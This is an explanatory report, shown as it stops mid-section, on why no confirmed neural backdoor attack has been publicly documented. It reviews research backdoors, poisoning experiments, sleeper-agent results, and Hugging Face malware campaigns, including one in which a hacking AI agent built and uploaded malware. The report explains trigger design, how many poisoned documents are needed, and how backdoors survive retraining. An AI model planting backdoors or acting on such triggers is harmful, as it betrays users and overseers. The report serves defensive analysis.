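# Why no confirmed neural backdoor attack has been publicly documented

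## What a neural backdoor is and what would count as a confirmed attack

A neural backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone deliberately plants in an AI model and that appears only when the model receives a particular input. On every other input the model works as its users expect. Researchers at New York University described the attack in 2017, and others have since built backdoors into language models, malware detectors and agents that play simple games. The review *SoK* (2025) surveyed 183 papers on defences alone. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports that TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, produced 19,264 models for testing detectors, roughly half of which contain trojans.

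As of December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a confirmed neural backdoor attack on real users. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that "hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild", and warned against reading this as a guarantee of safety. Possible explanations include that few attackers are interested and that few victims are willing to talk. Comparing these explanations requires a precise definition of "backdoor", because people use the word for several different attacks, some of which have certainly happened.

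### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A neural network is a long calculation that turns input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into an output, such as a label or the next word of a sentence. It does this by multiplying and adding numbers through many layers. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. A large model has billions of them, and they determine its behaviour. The code that carries out the calculation is short by comparison and much the same from one model to the next.

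Developers usually set a network's weights by training it. They give the network examples with known answers, measure how far its outputs are from those answers, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. If F_θ is the network with weights θ, they are looking for the θ that minimises the total error Σ L(F_θ(xᵢ), zᵢ), where the xᵢ are the example inputs, the zᵢ are the correct answers and L measures the error on each example. Training favours any rule that fits the examples, whether or not the developer wanted the network to learn it, and most backdoors depend on this.

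Training a model from scratch is expensive, so many people fine-tune one that someone else has trained, which means they continue its training on a smaller set of their own data. Fine-tuning can take a few hours where the original training took weeks. It works best with open-weight models, whose weights are available to download. The person fine-tuning the model inherits whatever those weights already contain.

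### A sticker on a stop sign

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied what a dishonest trainer could do to a customer in this position. They trained a detector for American road signs on a public collection of 8,612 images, plus altered copies with a small picture, about the size of a Post-it note, on the sign. They labelled the altered stop signs "speed limit". The small picture is the trigger, the input feature that activates the backdoor. The payload is what the model then does, in this case classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

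Three backdoored versions of the detector, with a yellow square, a bomb and a flower as triggers, misclassified between 90.3% and 94.2% of the stop signs that carried the trigger, a share known as the attack success rate. On ordinary images their average accuracy was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without a backdoor, so a customer who checked only the average would have had little reason to refuse any of them. However, the bomb version recognised only 76.3% of ordinary speed-limit signs, against 88.3% for the detector without a backdoor, and a customer who checked the results for each type of sign might have questioned the gap. When the researchers photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it on it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

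Gu and colleagues explain the mechanism by imagining two networks side by side, one that classifies the sign and one that detects the trigger and overrides the first network's output when the trigger is present. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the customer has chosen the design, so training has to build the trigger detection into the same weights that classify signs. In one of the road-sign detectors, the researchers found groups of neurons, the network's individual units of calculation, that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. Some of the backdoor's effect also survived retraining. After the final layers were retrained to recognize Swedish signs, the detector scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, while a detector without the backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

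Their definition of a successful attack has two conditions. The backdoored weights must reach the customer's minimum score on the customer's own test images. For every input that contains the trigger, the network must also give the output the attacker chose, which differs from what an honestly trained network would give. The customer's test images contain no triggers, so the customer can't use them to check the second condition.

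Later work kept this structure but used different triggers and payloads. Triggers can be subtler than a sticker. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) describes a demonstration on brain-computer interfaces in which the trigger was a filter applied to the signal. In a language model, the trigger may be a phrase, a topic or a date, and the payload may be a false answer or a flaw in the code that the model writes. Microsoft says such a model has learned a conditional instruction, and notes that people also call these models "sleeper agents". An attacker does not always need to train anything. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a technique named Lazarus that directly alters fewer than ten rarely active neurons. In one example, a change of date led an agent, a model that can operate a computer,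 to download and run the attacker's code. Microsoft had seen no attacker use the technique.

### Other attacks that go by the same name

Malicious code in a model file attacks the computer and may not affect the model's answers. Some file formats can carry code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. Microsoft treats such code as ordinary malware, which malware scanners should handle, and distinguishes it from behaviour the model has learned. The SafeTensors format was a response to code hidden in model files, but as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out, it does not protect against malicious behaviour in the weights themselves.

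Hidden text in a chat template comes much closer to a neural backdoor, because it can have both a trigger and a payload. A chat template is a small script that ships with a language model and formats each conversation before the model reads it. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered templates so that a chosen phrase in the user's message caused the script to add instructions to the model's input. Factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when the phrase was present, and the researchers measured no loss when it was absent. They call this a backdoor, and a user who saw only the answers could hardly tell it from one in the weights. However, the weights are unchanged, and restoring the original template removes the attack. An engineer can also open a template and read it, which nobody can do with several billion weights. Prompt injection,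 in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read, also leaves the weights unchanged.

The term "data poisoning" also causes confusion, because an attacker who plants material in training data may want to install a backdoor or may only want to make the model worse. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) compares making a model worse to a denial-of-service attack: accuracy falls across the board, no trigger is needed, and the owner can notice the damage by testing. A backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs roughly unchanged. Reese and colleagues list attempts to degrade Gmail's spam filter among real attacks on AI systems. Those attackers gradually shifted what the filter treated as spam, aiming to make it worse rather than to install a backdoor.

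### Four tests for a confirmed case

For a backdoor attack to count as confirmed, published evidence has to establish four things:

1. The mechanism lies in the model's weights.
2. Someone planted it deliberately.
3. That person's purpose was malicious and not research.
4. The model reached real users, who relied on it.

The backdoor in the *BadNets* stop sign demonstration meets two of the criteria for a confirmed attack, because it was in the model's weights and was planted deliberately. It doesn't meet the criteria for purpose or users, because researchers built it, made sure no cars were around when they photographed the sign, and then removed the sticky note.

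Without the requirement about weights, there would be no puzzle, because malicious models with triggers are already on record. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes five malicious models on the largest public model-sharing platform, some of which respond to a trigger phrase. The trigger logic is in the chat template, which is a script, and the weights play no special part. These are real attacks, but they show that criminals will tamper with a script, which takes far less skill and access than tampering with what a model has learned. A strict reading of the requirement also excludes a rare kind of backdoor, described by Reese and colleagues, that is in a network's architecture (the design of the calculation) instead of its learned numbers.

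Deliberate planting matters because ordinary training also produces models that fail on particular inputs. When a network keeps misreading one category, Reese and colleagues explain, an examiner may be unable to tell a trojan from bad training. False positives troubled their programme throughout, even though its organisers had built the test models and knew which ones contained trojans. Adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker tunes to fool a finished model nobody has tampered with, can also look like backdoors. Some take the form of a patch that works on almost any image. Gao and colleagues liken such a patch to a "ghost" backdoor because its effect resembles a trigger's, although nobody planted one. If accidental weaknesses counted as attacks, a great many untampered models would qualify, including those with natural trojans, which are trigger-like flaws left by ordinary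 training.

Whether a backdoor counts as an attack depends largely on its purpose, as PoisonGPT shows. Researchers put a tampered language model on a public platform under a name that users could mistake for the genuine one, and the model output a falsehood. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, cites it as evidence that the trojan threat "has already happened in the wild". Reese and colleagues discuss it among academic proofs of concept. The two accounts agree that it was a demonstration and differ only on whether a demonstration counts as an attack. If it does, every trojaned model that researchers have released could also count, and TrojAI alone made more than nine thousand. Some deliberate backdoors are protective. Gao and colleagues describe model owners who plant one as a hidden mark so that they can later prove that a copy is theirs. Such a mark has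 a trigger and a payload, as a malicious backdoor does, so an examiner who found it in the weights would need evidence from outside the model to determine its purpose.

A backdoor counts as an attack, rather than an attempt, only if the model had real users. A backdoored model that nobody runs does no harm, and a developer who catches a backdoor before release has prevented an attack. If attempts counted, a single malicious upload would be enough to confirm an attack. Download figures are only weak evidence of use because, as Düzgün notes, Hugging Face counts downloads and not people, and the count doesn't distinguish a security researcher's download from a hospital's. The payload does not need to have run, so a malicious backdoor in a model that a bank had deployed would qualify even if an engineer found it before anyone supplied the trigger.

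### From attempt to public record

A case that could pass all four tests can still drop out at several points before it becomes known. The competing explanations for the lack of confirmed attacks differ on where most cases drop out.

| Step | What has to happen | Explanation that places the loss at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted | An attacker prefers a backdoor in the weights to other means | Cheaper attacks achieve the same ends |
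| Planted and surviving | The attacker gets at the data, the training or the weights, and the backdoor lasts until the model is in use | Planting a durable backdoor is harder in practice than in a laboratory |
| Found | Someone notices the behaviour or examines the weights | Detectors miss backdoors, few people look, or too little time has passed |
| Shown deliberate | Investigators rule out accident and establish a malicious purpose | Backdoors pass for ordinary faults |
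| Published | Someone who knows releases enough evidence for others to check | Victims and developers keep quiet |

If attackers do not want backdoors or cannot make them last, then few exist, and the lack of publicly confirmed attacks is good news. But if attacks go unconfirmed because nobody finds them, nobody can prove intent or nobody publishes, backdoors could still be active in models that people use every day.

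The explanations can all be partly true. Fogel and colleagues rate poisoning during training as requiring many resources from an attacker and a template backdoor as requiring few. This is a reason to expect few attempts on the weights, but it has no bearing on whether anyone would notice the attempts that did occur. The chance that an attack becomes a public case is the product of its chances of getting past each of the five steps, so if a moderate share of attacks failed at every step, the record could be as empty as if no attack could get past one of them.

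The steps also influence one another. Poor detection makes backdoors more attractive to attackers, so anyone who attributes the lack of known cases to poor detection has to explain why more attackers have not used them. The lack of known cases may also give companies little reason to pay for searches, and without searches, any existing backdoor is less likely to become known.

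## What the public record contains

The claim that no confirmed attack is on record has to rest on indirect evidence, namely what well-placed organisations say they have seen and what investigators have found on model-sharing platforms. As of early December 2026, researchers have planted backdoors in weights and criminals have put malware in the files that surround the weights, but no published case shows criminals planting a backdoor in the weights themselves.

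### Statements from organisations that might have seen an attack

Reese and colleagues made the broadest statement in January 2026, when they wrote that hidden triggers were not turning up in the wild. They know the research very well, but TrojAI, which they organised, tested its detectors on models it had built for the purpose. They therefore probably knew more about what researchers could do than about what criminals were doing. Their statement is also almost a year old.

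Microsoft said more recently that it had not seen attackers use Lazarus, the neuron-editing technique, according to both Pogorelec and The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026). Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) came out on 10 November alongside a paper on the technique. Microsoft has a threat intelligence team and sells security software, so it had a fair chance of hearing about a new kind of attack on its customers.

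However, few attackers could have known about Lazarus when Microsoft made the statement, and almost any new technique has no known users in the week its inventors publish it. According to *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, came up with the core idea in February 2026. The researchers told security teams at Microsoft and elsewhere, spent months testing the technique and building defences, and published in November. Anyone who used Lazarus before then must have discovered it independently or heard about it from someone who knew.

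The statement also leaves out older ways to plant a backdoor. Zeng and colleagues list several, including poisoning the data used for a model's initial training or fine-tuning, and earlier methods of editing weights directly. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), published two days after the Lazarus post, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can let an attacker run code on a victim's machine. If a criminal had used one of these methods, Microsoft's statement about Lazarus would still be true.

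Security companies are also limited in what they can observe. In the main Lazarus demonstration, the payload is a command that downloads and runs a program, and security software on the victim's computer might well record that command. The log would show what the agent did but not that a handful of neurons had caused it, and an analyst could easily blame a malicious web page that the agent had read. A backdoor that makes a model give a false answer or write slightly flawed code might leave no suspicious command. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that backdoored models behave normally almost all the time. The lack of observed attacks is therefore weaker evidence against backdoors in weights than it would be against ordinary malware.

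The examples that specialists choose are some further evidence that no real backdoor attack has been publicly confirmed. Zeng and colleagues argue that companies should audit weights as they audit code, and a real attack would have been strong support for their case. The serious incidents in their introduction are a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and an espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude Code to automate part of their work. As they describe them, neither involved a trigger in a model's weights. Their example of an altered model on a public platform is PoisonGPT, which they call a proof of concept. They could cite only public cases, but this section concerns only the public record.

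### Incident catalogues

Public catalogues of AI incidents seem the natural place to look for a confirmed backdoor attack. The best known for security is ATLAS, a database of the methods attackers use against machine learning systems. MITRE, an American research organisation, built it with partners including Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks. The AI Incident Database is broader. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, drew on both to assemble what they describe as 89 real-world attack scenarios. They attribute 15 to ATLAS, 60 to the AI Incident Database and 13 to the research literature, although these figures add up to 88.

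Tidjon and Khomh's study is too old to establish what the catalogues contain in December 2026, but it shows why both entries and missing entries need careful reading. They count scenarios from the literature as "real-world" attacks. A researcher who fools a commercial product has attacked a real system, but the attack has no criminal or victim. To find out whether criminals have used neural backdoors, a reader would have to check who carried out each listed attack and why.

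Catalogues also describe methods that attackers could use, whether or not anyone has used them. Tidjon and Khomh, for example, list backdoors among the weaknesses of training data and as something an attacker might achieve by poisoning it. Editors who list backdoors as a method in a database take the threat seriously, but they do not necessarily know of a case.

A backdoor attack's absence from a catalogue does not show that it never happened, either. Tidjon and Khomh searched the AI Incident Database and the literature for attacks that ATLAS had missed. A catalogue can lack a case because its editors have not added it yet. More importantly, editors mostly depend on published reports, so a backdoor that a victim kept quiet about would be missing from the catalogues as well as from the news. The lack of cases in the catalogues and the lack of cases in the press are therefore largely the same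 piece of evidence, and counting both would exaggerate how much is known.

### Five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories

The closest publicly recorded case to a neural backdoor attack dates from November 2026. On 26 November, Düzgün, writing for the security site Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories (folders that hold a model and its supporting files) on Hugging Face. Five were malicious, and people had downloaded them 2,428 times by the next day. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives a timeline and a breakdown by account. A RAT, or remote access trojan, is a program that lets an attacker control someone else's computer, and it is unrelated to a neural trojan despite the shared name.

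Two accounts were responsible. The larger campaign came from one named Mir2k, which created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and named after models that were expected to be released soon. The other two held "uncensored" language models, which are modified to refuse fewer requests. The attacker had added a Windows program named ollie to the end of each model file, after the weights. Software that runs such files reads only the parts listed in the file's header, so the program did not affect how the model loaded or answered.

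At first the chat templates in Mir2k's models were harmless. On 26 November the attacker replaced them with versions that told the model to begin every reply with a line of code. Pasting that line into PowerShell, a command tool in Windows, would extract ollie from the model file and start it. Ollie steals passwords saved in browsers, targets cryptocurrency wallets, records keystrokes and webcam images, and mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus software and the scanners that look for malicious code in model files raised no alert. Mir2k's two models account for 1,946 of the downloads.

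The second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small language model, which were downloaded 482 times in total. When a user's message contained the trigger phrase "What is", the chat template added a fake system instruction telling the model to download a program from a compromised website and run it. This could work only if the user had set the model up as an agent with permission to run commands. Düzgün did not recover the program, so its exact purpose is unknown.

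Backdoor researchers usually pick a rare trigger so that nobody sets off the payload while testing the model, but the trigger here is "What is", which must be one of the most common ways to begin a question. An engineer who gave one of these models access to a test computer and asked it a simple question could have discovered the attack within minutes. Mir2k's models have no trigger phrase because their altered template affects every reply.

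Düzgün's headline refers to more than 2,400 victims, but that is the number of downloads, and fewer people may have been affected. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November received the hidden program without the template that would lead them to start it. After that date, a user still had to paste the command. The evidence shows that criminals offered these models to the public and that people downloaded them, but not how many computers the attackers controlled as a result.

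### What the Malspark scan examined

A scan of 3.27 million repositories found no backdoored weights, but this is not strong evidence that none exist, because the scan did not look for them. ThreatRoundup reports reading 572,184 chat templates as text, without running any of them. Düzgün's detection tool also checks for extra data after the end of the weights, and it doesn't run the model either. These methods suit the attacks they found, because a template is a readable script and the file's header specifies where the weights should end, so anything beyond that point is suspect.

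A backdoor in the weights would pass both checks, because it changes some of the numbers in the file but adds nothing after the weights and needs no change to the template. Düzgün's tool can also rebuild an infected file as a clean one, but it keeps the weights unchanged, so the rebuilt file would still contain any backdoor in them.

The five malicious repositories amounted to about one in 650,000 on the day of the scan. That rate covers only malicious templates and hidden programs in public repositories on Hugging Face. It excludes private models and other platforms, such as Ollama, a rival service where timdedid had also put a copy. The result also depended on the date, because a day or two earlier Mir2k's templates would still have looked harmless and only the extra data would have exposed the files.

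Malware can also sit inside a model's weights without being a neural backdoor. Düzgün mentions EvilModel, a 2021 research project that stored a malicious program in the least significant digits of a model's weights, where changes have little effect on its answers. The model only stores the malware, which another program has to extract and run, and the network has learned nothing new. To confirm a neural backdoor, an investigator who found malware in the weights would therefore still have to show that the weights produced the harmful behaviour when the model ran.

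### Fake models that mine cryptocurrency and steal passwords

Other attacks on Hugging Face in 2026 were even less like a neural backdoor, and several included no working model. The Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes the largest by downloads, a campaign that the company Pluto Security uncovered in October. Pluto found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, with more than 32,000 downloads. The attacker presented them as small test versions of Qwen2, a Chinese open-weight model, and seems to have targeted people who run models on servers with powerful graphics cards.

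The most popular of these repositories had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained no neural network. It held a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a normal part of the operating system, and deleted any rival miners. The script ran before any model would have loaded, if the user had switched on a setting that lets a model's publisher supply code. Antipov writes that users received hidden miners and "backdoors". Here "backdoor" has its older computer security meaning of a connection that lets the attacker issue commands to the server.

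Unlike the Malspark findings, Pluto's include direct signs of harm. The company estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. Pluto attributes the campaign to a Chinese-speaking attacker with a financial motive but has not identified anyone. Hugging Face and the Chinese platform ModelScope removed the first group of accounts, but the attacker returned within days with 19 more repositories.

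JFrog, another security company, described a case on 24 November, which ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent built for hacking had made, uploaded and tested a fake version of a Llama model. Its files contained code for stealing passwords and access keys. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and posted the agent's keys to Hugging Face. Five hours later the same account published a second fake model, which had no weights, and Hugging Face's checks gave no warning. The platform disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no sign of a real victim and could not identify the person directing the agent.

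Smaller cases follow the same pattern. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository from March that was presented as a language model but contained a 10.2-kilobyte file that gave an attacker control of the computer. It had 108 downloads in three days, and the platform's scanners either reported no issue or had not yet run. In December, The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reported on attackers who had used 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (pages that host small applications) to advertise fake computer game cheats. Those attackers had no use for AI models and were simply using a well-known website.

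Criminals clearly know about Hugging Face, and outside investigators look for them there and publish what they find, sometimes within a day. A general lack of interest in the platform on either side therefore does not explain why no neural backdoor has been confirmed. But the evidence in all these cases was something a person could read, such as a script, a program or an odd instruction in a template. Pluto found its first group of repositories because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Automated checks still missed much of this malware, so their failure to flag a backdoor in billions of unreadable weights is very weak evidence that none exists.

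### A claim that it has already happened

Some writers say that real attacks with backdoored models have taken place. Mada, whose article describes planting a backdoor in five open-weight models, writes that the threat "has already happened in the wild". The same sentence gives two other reasons for concern: OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, includes supply-chain attacks and data poisoning in its list for language models, and the US standards agency NIST includes the threat in its classification of attacks on machine learning. Both listings show that experts consider the attack possible, but neither is a claim that somebody has carried one out.

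The next sentence supports that remark with PoisonGPT, a demonstration that the company Mithril Security published in 2023. As Zeng and colleagues describe it, Mithril's researchers edited the weights of an open language model, GPT-J-6B, to make it produce one chosen falsehood. They then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face and showed that it still performed normally on standard tests.

PoisonGPT produced the falsehood only when someone asked about a particular subject, so on a generous reading it had a trigger, but there was no attacker. Security specialists normally call an attack "in the wild" when somebody is using it against real targets, and Mada appears to extend the phrase to anything available on a public website.

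Mada works for AISLE, a company that sells security software and is developing defences against trojaned models, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. That is a reason to check the article's account of the history, though not to doubt its experiment. The history is easy to check because the article names its example, PoisonGPT. If a later writer repeated the claim without naming PoisonGPT, it would be much harder to trace, and readers could come to believe that a crime had taken place when none has been reported.

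### The cases against the four tests

The table shows which of the four tests for a confirmed attack each case meets. It leaves out models that behave oddly on certain inputs without an established cause, because they raise a separate problem of proof.

| Case | In the weights? | Deliberate? | Malicious? | Real users relied on the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No, a demonstration | Not shown |
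| Lazarus, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | No, research | No, tests only |
| Fake Qwen2 model, March 2026 | No, a malicious file with no model | Yes | Yes | No model to rely on; 108 downloads |
| Pluto's impostor models, September–October 2026 | No, code supplied with the model | Yes | Yes | Machines ran the miner, but the most popular repository had no model |
| JFrog's credential stealers, November 2026 | No, code in the model's files | Yes | Yes | No known victim |
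| Mir2k models, November 2026 | No, chat template and an added program | Yes | Yes | Likely; 1,946 downloads |
| timdedid models, November 2026 | No, chat template with a trigger phrase | Yes | Yes | Likely; 482 downloads |

Researchers created both of the cases that pass the first test, and every case with a malicious purpose fails it. The two Malspark campaigns come closest to a confirmed case because they involved working models that people probably used, and either would have become one if the method had been different. The Mir2k attacker did not need to persuade anyone to trust unofficial weights. People usually make "uncensored" models by altering the original weights, so those who downloaded them had already accepted a stranger's changes. The attacker could have put a backdoor among those changes but instead hid a Windows program at the end of the file.

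## How hard it is to plant a backdoor that survives

The Mir2k attacker may have left the weights alone because a working backdoor is hard to make. That difficulty could explain why no attack has been publicly confirmed, either because attackers don't try or because they fail without anyone noticing, as when training erases the backdoor and leaves nothing for an investigator to find.

The difficulty of planting a backdoor depends largely on what the attacker can access. Anyone can publish text that a developer might later collect as training data. Anyone can also upload altered weights, but someone then has to choose them over the originals. Tampering inside a developer's own systems requires working there or breaking in.

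### Poisoning text on the public web

Developers begin a language model by pretraining it to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. An attacker can plant documents there without access to the developer, but might need to plant a great deal of text. Earlier experiments measured poisoned text as a percentage of the training data, and the same percentage amounts to far more text for a large model than for a small one. To reach 0.1% of a collection of 260 billion tokens (words and fragments of words), an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens.

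Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage of poisoned training data matters. They pretrained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. They trained the larger models on proportionally more clean text. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger string appeared. The researchers measured how much less predictable the output became after the trigger, using a score called perplexity, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

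With 250 documents, models of every size finished training with a rise of more than 200, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, roughly 1/600 of the 0.1% used in earlier work.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the payload because they could measure it during pretraining. Many harmful payloads only become measurable after post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant or an agent. Their experiment shows that a few hundred documents can train a model to respond to a trigger with a crude change in output. It doesn't show that the backdoor would survive post-training, or that 250 documents would be enough for a payload an attacker could use, and the researchers state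 that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. In a smaller experiment, the payload was a switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than the percentage, but further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers some theory on why such a small share can work. It analyses a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a fraction π of one class and changes the labels on those points. A purely linear neuron responds to the trigger only through a shift in the average of the poisoned points. Success then depends on πα², so an attacker who poisons a hundredth as many points needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron can also learn a feature of its own, that feature becomes a trigger detector. Success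 then depends on πα⁴, and the same reduction in poisoned points requires a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. In both cases, accuracy on clean points barely changes.

The second formula is more relevant because modern networks learn features. However, it does not predict that a constant number of poisoned documents would be enough as the dataset grows. With the same number of poisoned documents in a dataset twenty times as large, the trigger would have to be about 2.1 times as strong. The analysis supports the direction of Souly and colleagues' result, but it covers only one neuron, which is much simpler than a language model.

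Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested much of what the gibberish experiment left out. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, poisoned only that stage, and then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a computer. The payload was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest agent produced the command on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was ordinary text that might already be on the victim's computer, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string. These figures count a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries produced the command, so the rates for a single try are lower. Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they did as well on ordinary tasks as agents without a backdoor.

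In this experiment, 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents with the rare trigger, the agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. Because the documents were short, they totaled about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. A similar amount of poisoned text therefore produced a reliable gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment but a very unreliable command backdoor in this one. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run and doesn't show how well the ordinary trigger would work with so few documents.

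The wording of the poison mattered even more than the choice of trigger. A second style of document, planted in the same quantity, succeeded 3.2% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the better style. An attacker who picked the wrong style could plant half a million documents with little effect and would not find out until the developer released the model. Success rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest agent to 92.7% for the largest, which suggests that commercial models might be easier targets. Confirming that would require pretraining a much larger model on poisoned text.

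### Handing over tampered weights

An attacker who publishes a finished checkpoint does not have to guess what data a developer will collect, and can test the backdoor before releasing the model. Planting a backdoor this way has been technically easy since Gu and colleagues backdoored road-sign detectors in 2017. Mada needed only one small fine-tune for each of five large open-weight models. Planting the backdoor was harder when the trigger was a concept instead of a fixed phrase, because the model could learn the wrong cue.

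Planting a backdoor now costs very little. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) used commercially available AI agents to backdoor five models that interpret images, for less than $30 per model. The models had between 0.5 and 4 billion weights. The backdoors succeeded 93–100% of the time in models that moderate content and 78–100% of the time in models that read text in images. The agent's safety filter stopped one further attempt. Lazarus, which came out the same month, requires changing fewer than ten neurons, according to Microsoft.

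Minnich and colleagues warn that coding agents are exposed to tampered post-training datasets as well as tampered weights. A developer who starts from clean weights could therefore still end up with a backdoor by fine-tuning on someone else's data.

The harder part is getting anyone to adopt the model. Companies do build products on weights they did not train. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Composer 2, Cursor's coding model, which started as the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. But such a company can download the weights from the organisation that made them, so an attacker would have to compromise that organisation or persuade people to take a copy from someone else. The thousands of downloads of Mir2k's and timdedid's models suggest that individuals will take such copies, but they are weaker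 evidence about companies.

A backdoored model also has to work well enough that people keep using it. The largest model in Zhan and colleagues' experiments, with 30 billion weights, solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming problems before they inserted a backdoor and 6.7% afterwards. A customer who ran that test would have rejected it. Their two smaller models solved none of the problems even before the backdoor, so the test could not show whether it harmed them. Other experiments, including Dabholkar and colleagues', kept normal performance almost intact, so the damage is not inevitable, but an attacker has to check for it.

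### Tampering from inside a developer

An employee or an intruder can choose which stage of training to attack. Banerjee, in a post for the compute policy team at the think tank IAPS, notes that someone with access to training data can poison it without leaving obvious traces in the finished model. Late stages are attractive because less training follows them. Hu and colleagues assume that post-training data is clean because developers usually curate it privately. That is reasonable when the attacker is an outsider, but not when the attacker is one of the people curating the data.

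An attacker also needs to poison only a little fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The attack required about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. They add that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though researchers have studied how feasible this is much less than they have studied poisoning web pages.

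For an insider, the machine learning is probably the easy part. The obstacles are getting access and avoiding colleagues' attention, and experiments on models cannot measure how difficult those are. If few people have access and most of them are honest, insider attacks could be rare even though each one would be technically simple.

### What can destroy a backdoor before release

Poisoned documents on the web must first get through data filtering, because developers discard a great deal of text before training, including duplicates and spam. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, a filter that caught 60% of the 250 poisoned documents would have left 100, the number at which the attack failed. An attacker can compensate by planting more. Hu and colleagues argue that filters would need to catch nearly every poisoned document, and that the ones they wrote would be hard to catch because they read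 like ordinary prose. However, they added their documents to a collection that others had already cleaned, so their success rates apply only if the poison gets through. They cite a 2026 study by Victoria Graf and colleagues as evidence that such content can enter realistic web-crawl pipelines.

Backdoors that get into a model then face post-training. The best-known evidence that they can survive it is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into language models and then tried to remove them with safety training. Microsoft's summary is that a range of safety methods failed. One of those methods was adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour. Huang, Puri and colleagues write in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) that it may even have taught the models to recognise their triggers better.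 Hubinger and colleagues had full control of the models and planted the backdoors after pretraining, so their result did not settle what would happen to backdoors from poisoned web data or to a backdoored model that a customer retrained for a new job.

Zhan and colleagues tested the second situation. They planted a backdoor that made a coding agent send its user's stored passwords and keys to an attacker. They then trained the model as an unsuspecting customer would, first by fine-tuning it on examples of good work and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. They also made a version hardened before release to withstand this training. The table gives the attack success rate at each stage, from 100 triggered tests per model.

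| Model size (weights) | Backdoor | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion | Hardened | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion | Hardened | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion | Hardened | 37% | 36% |

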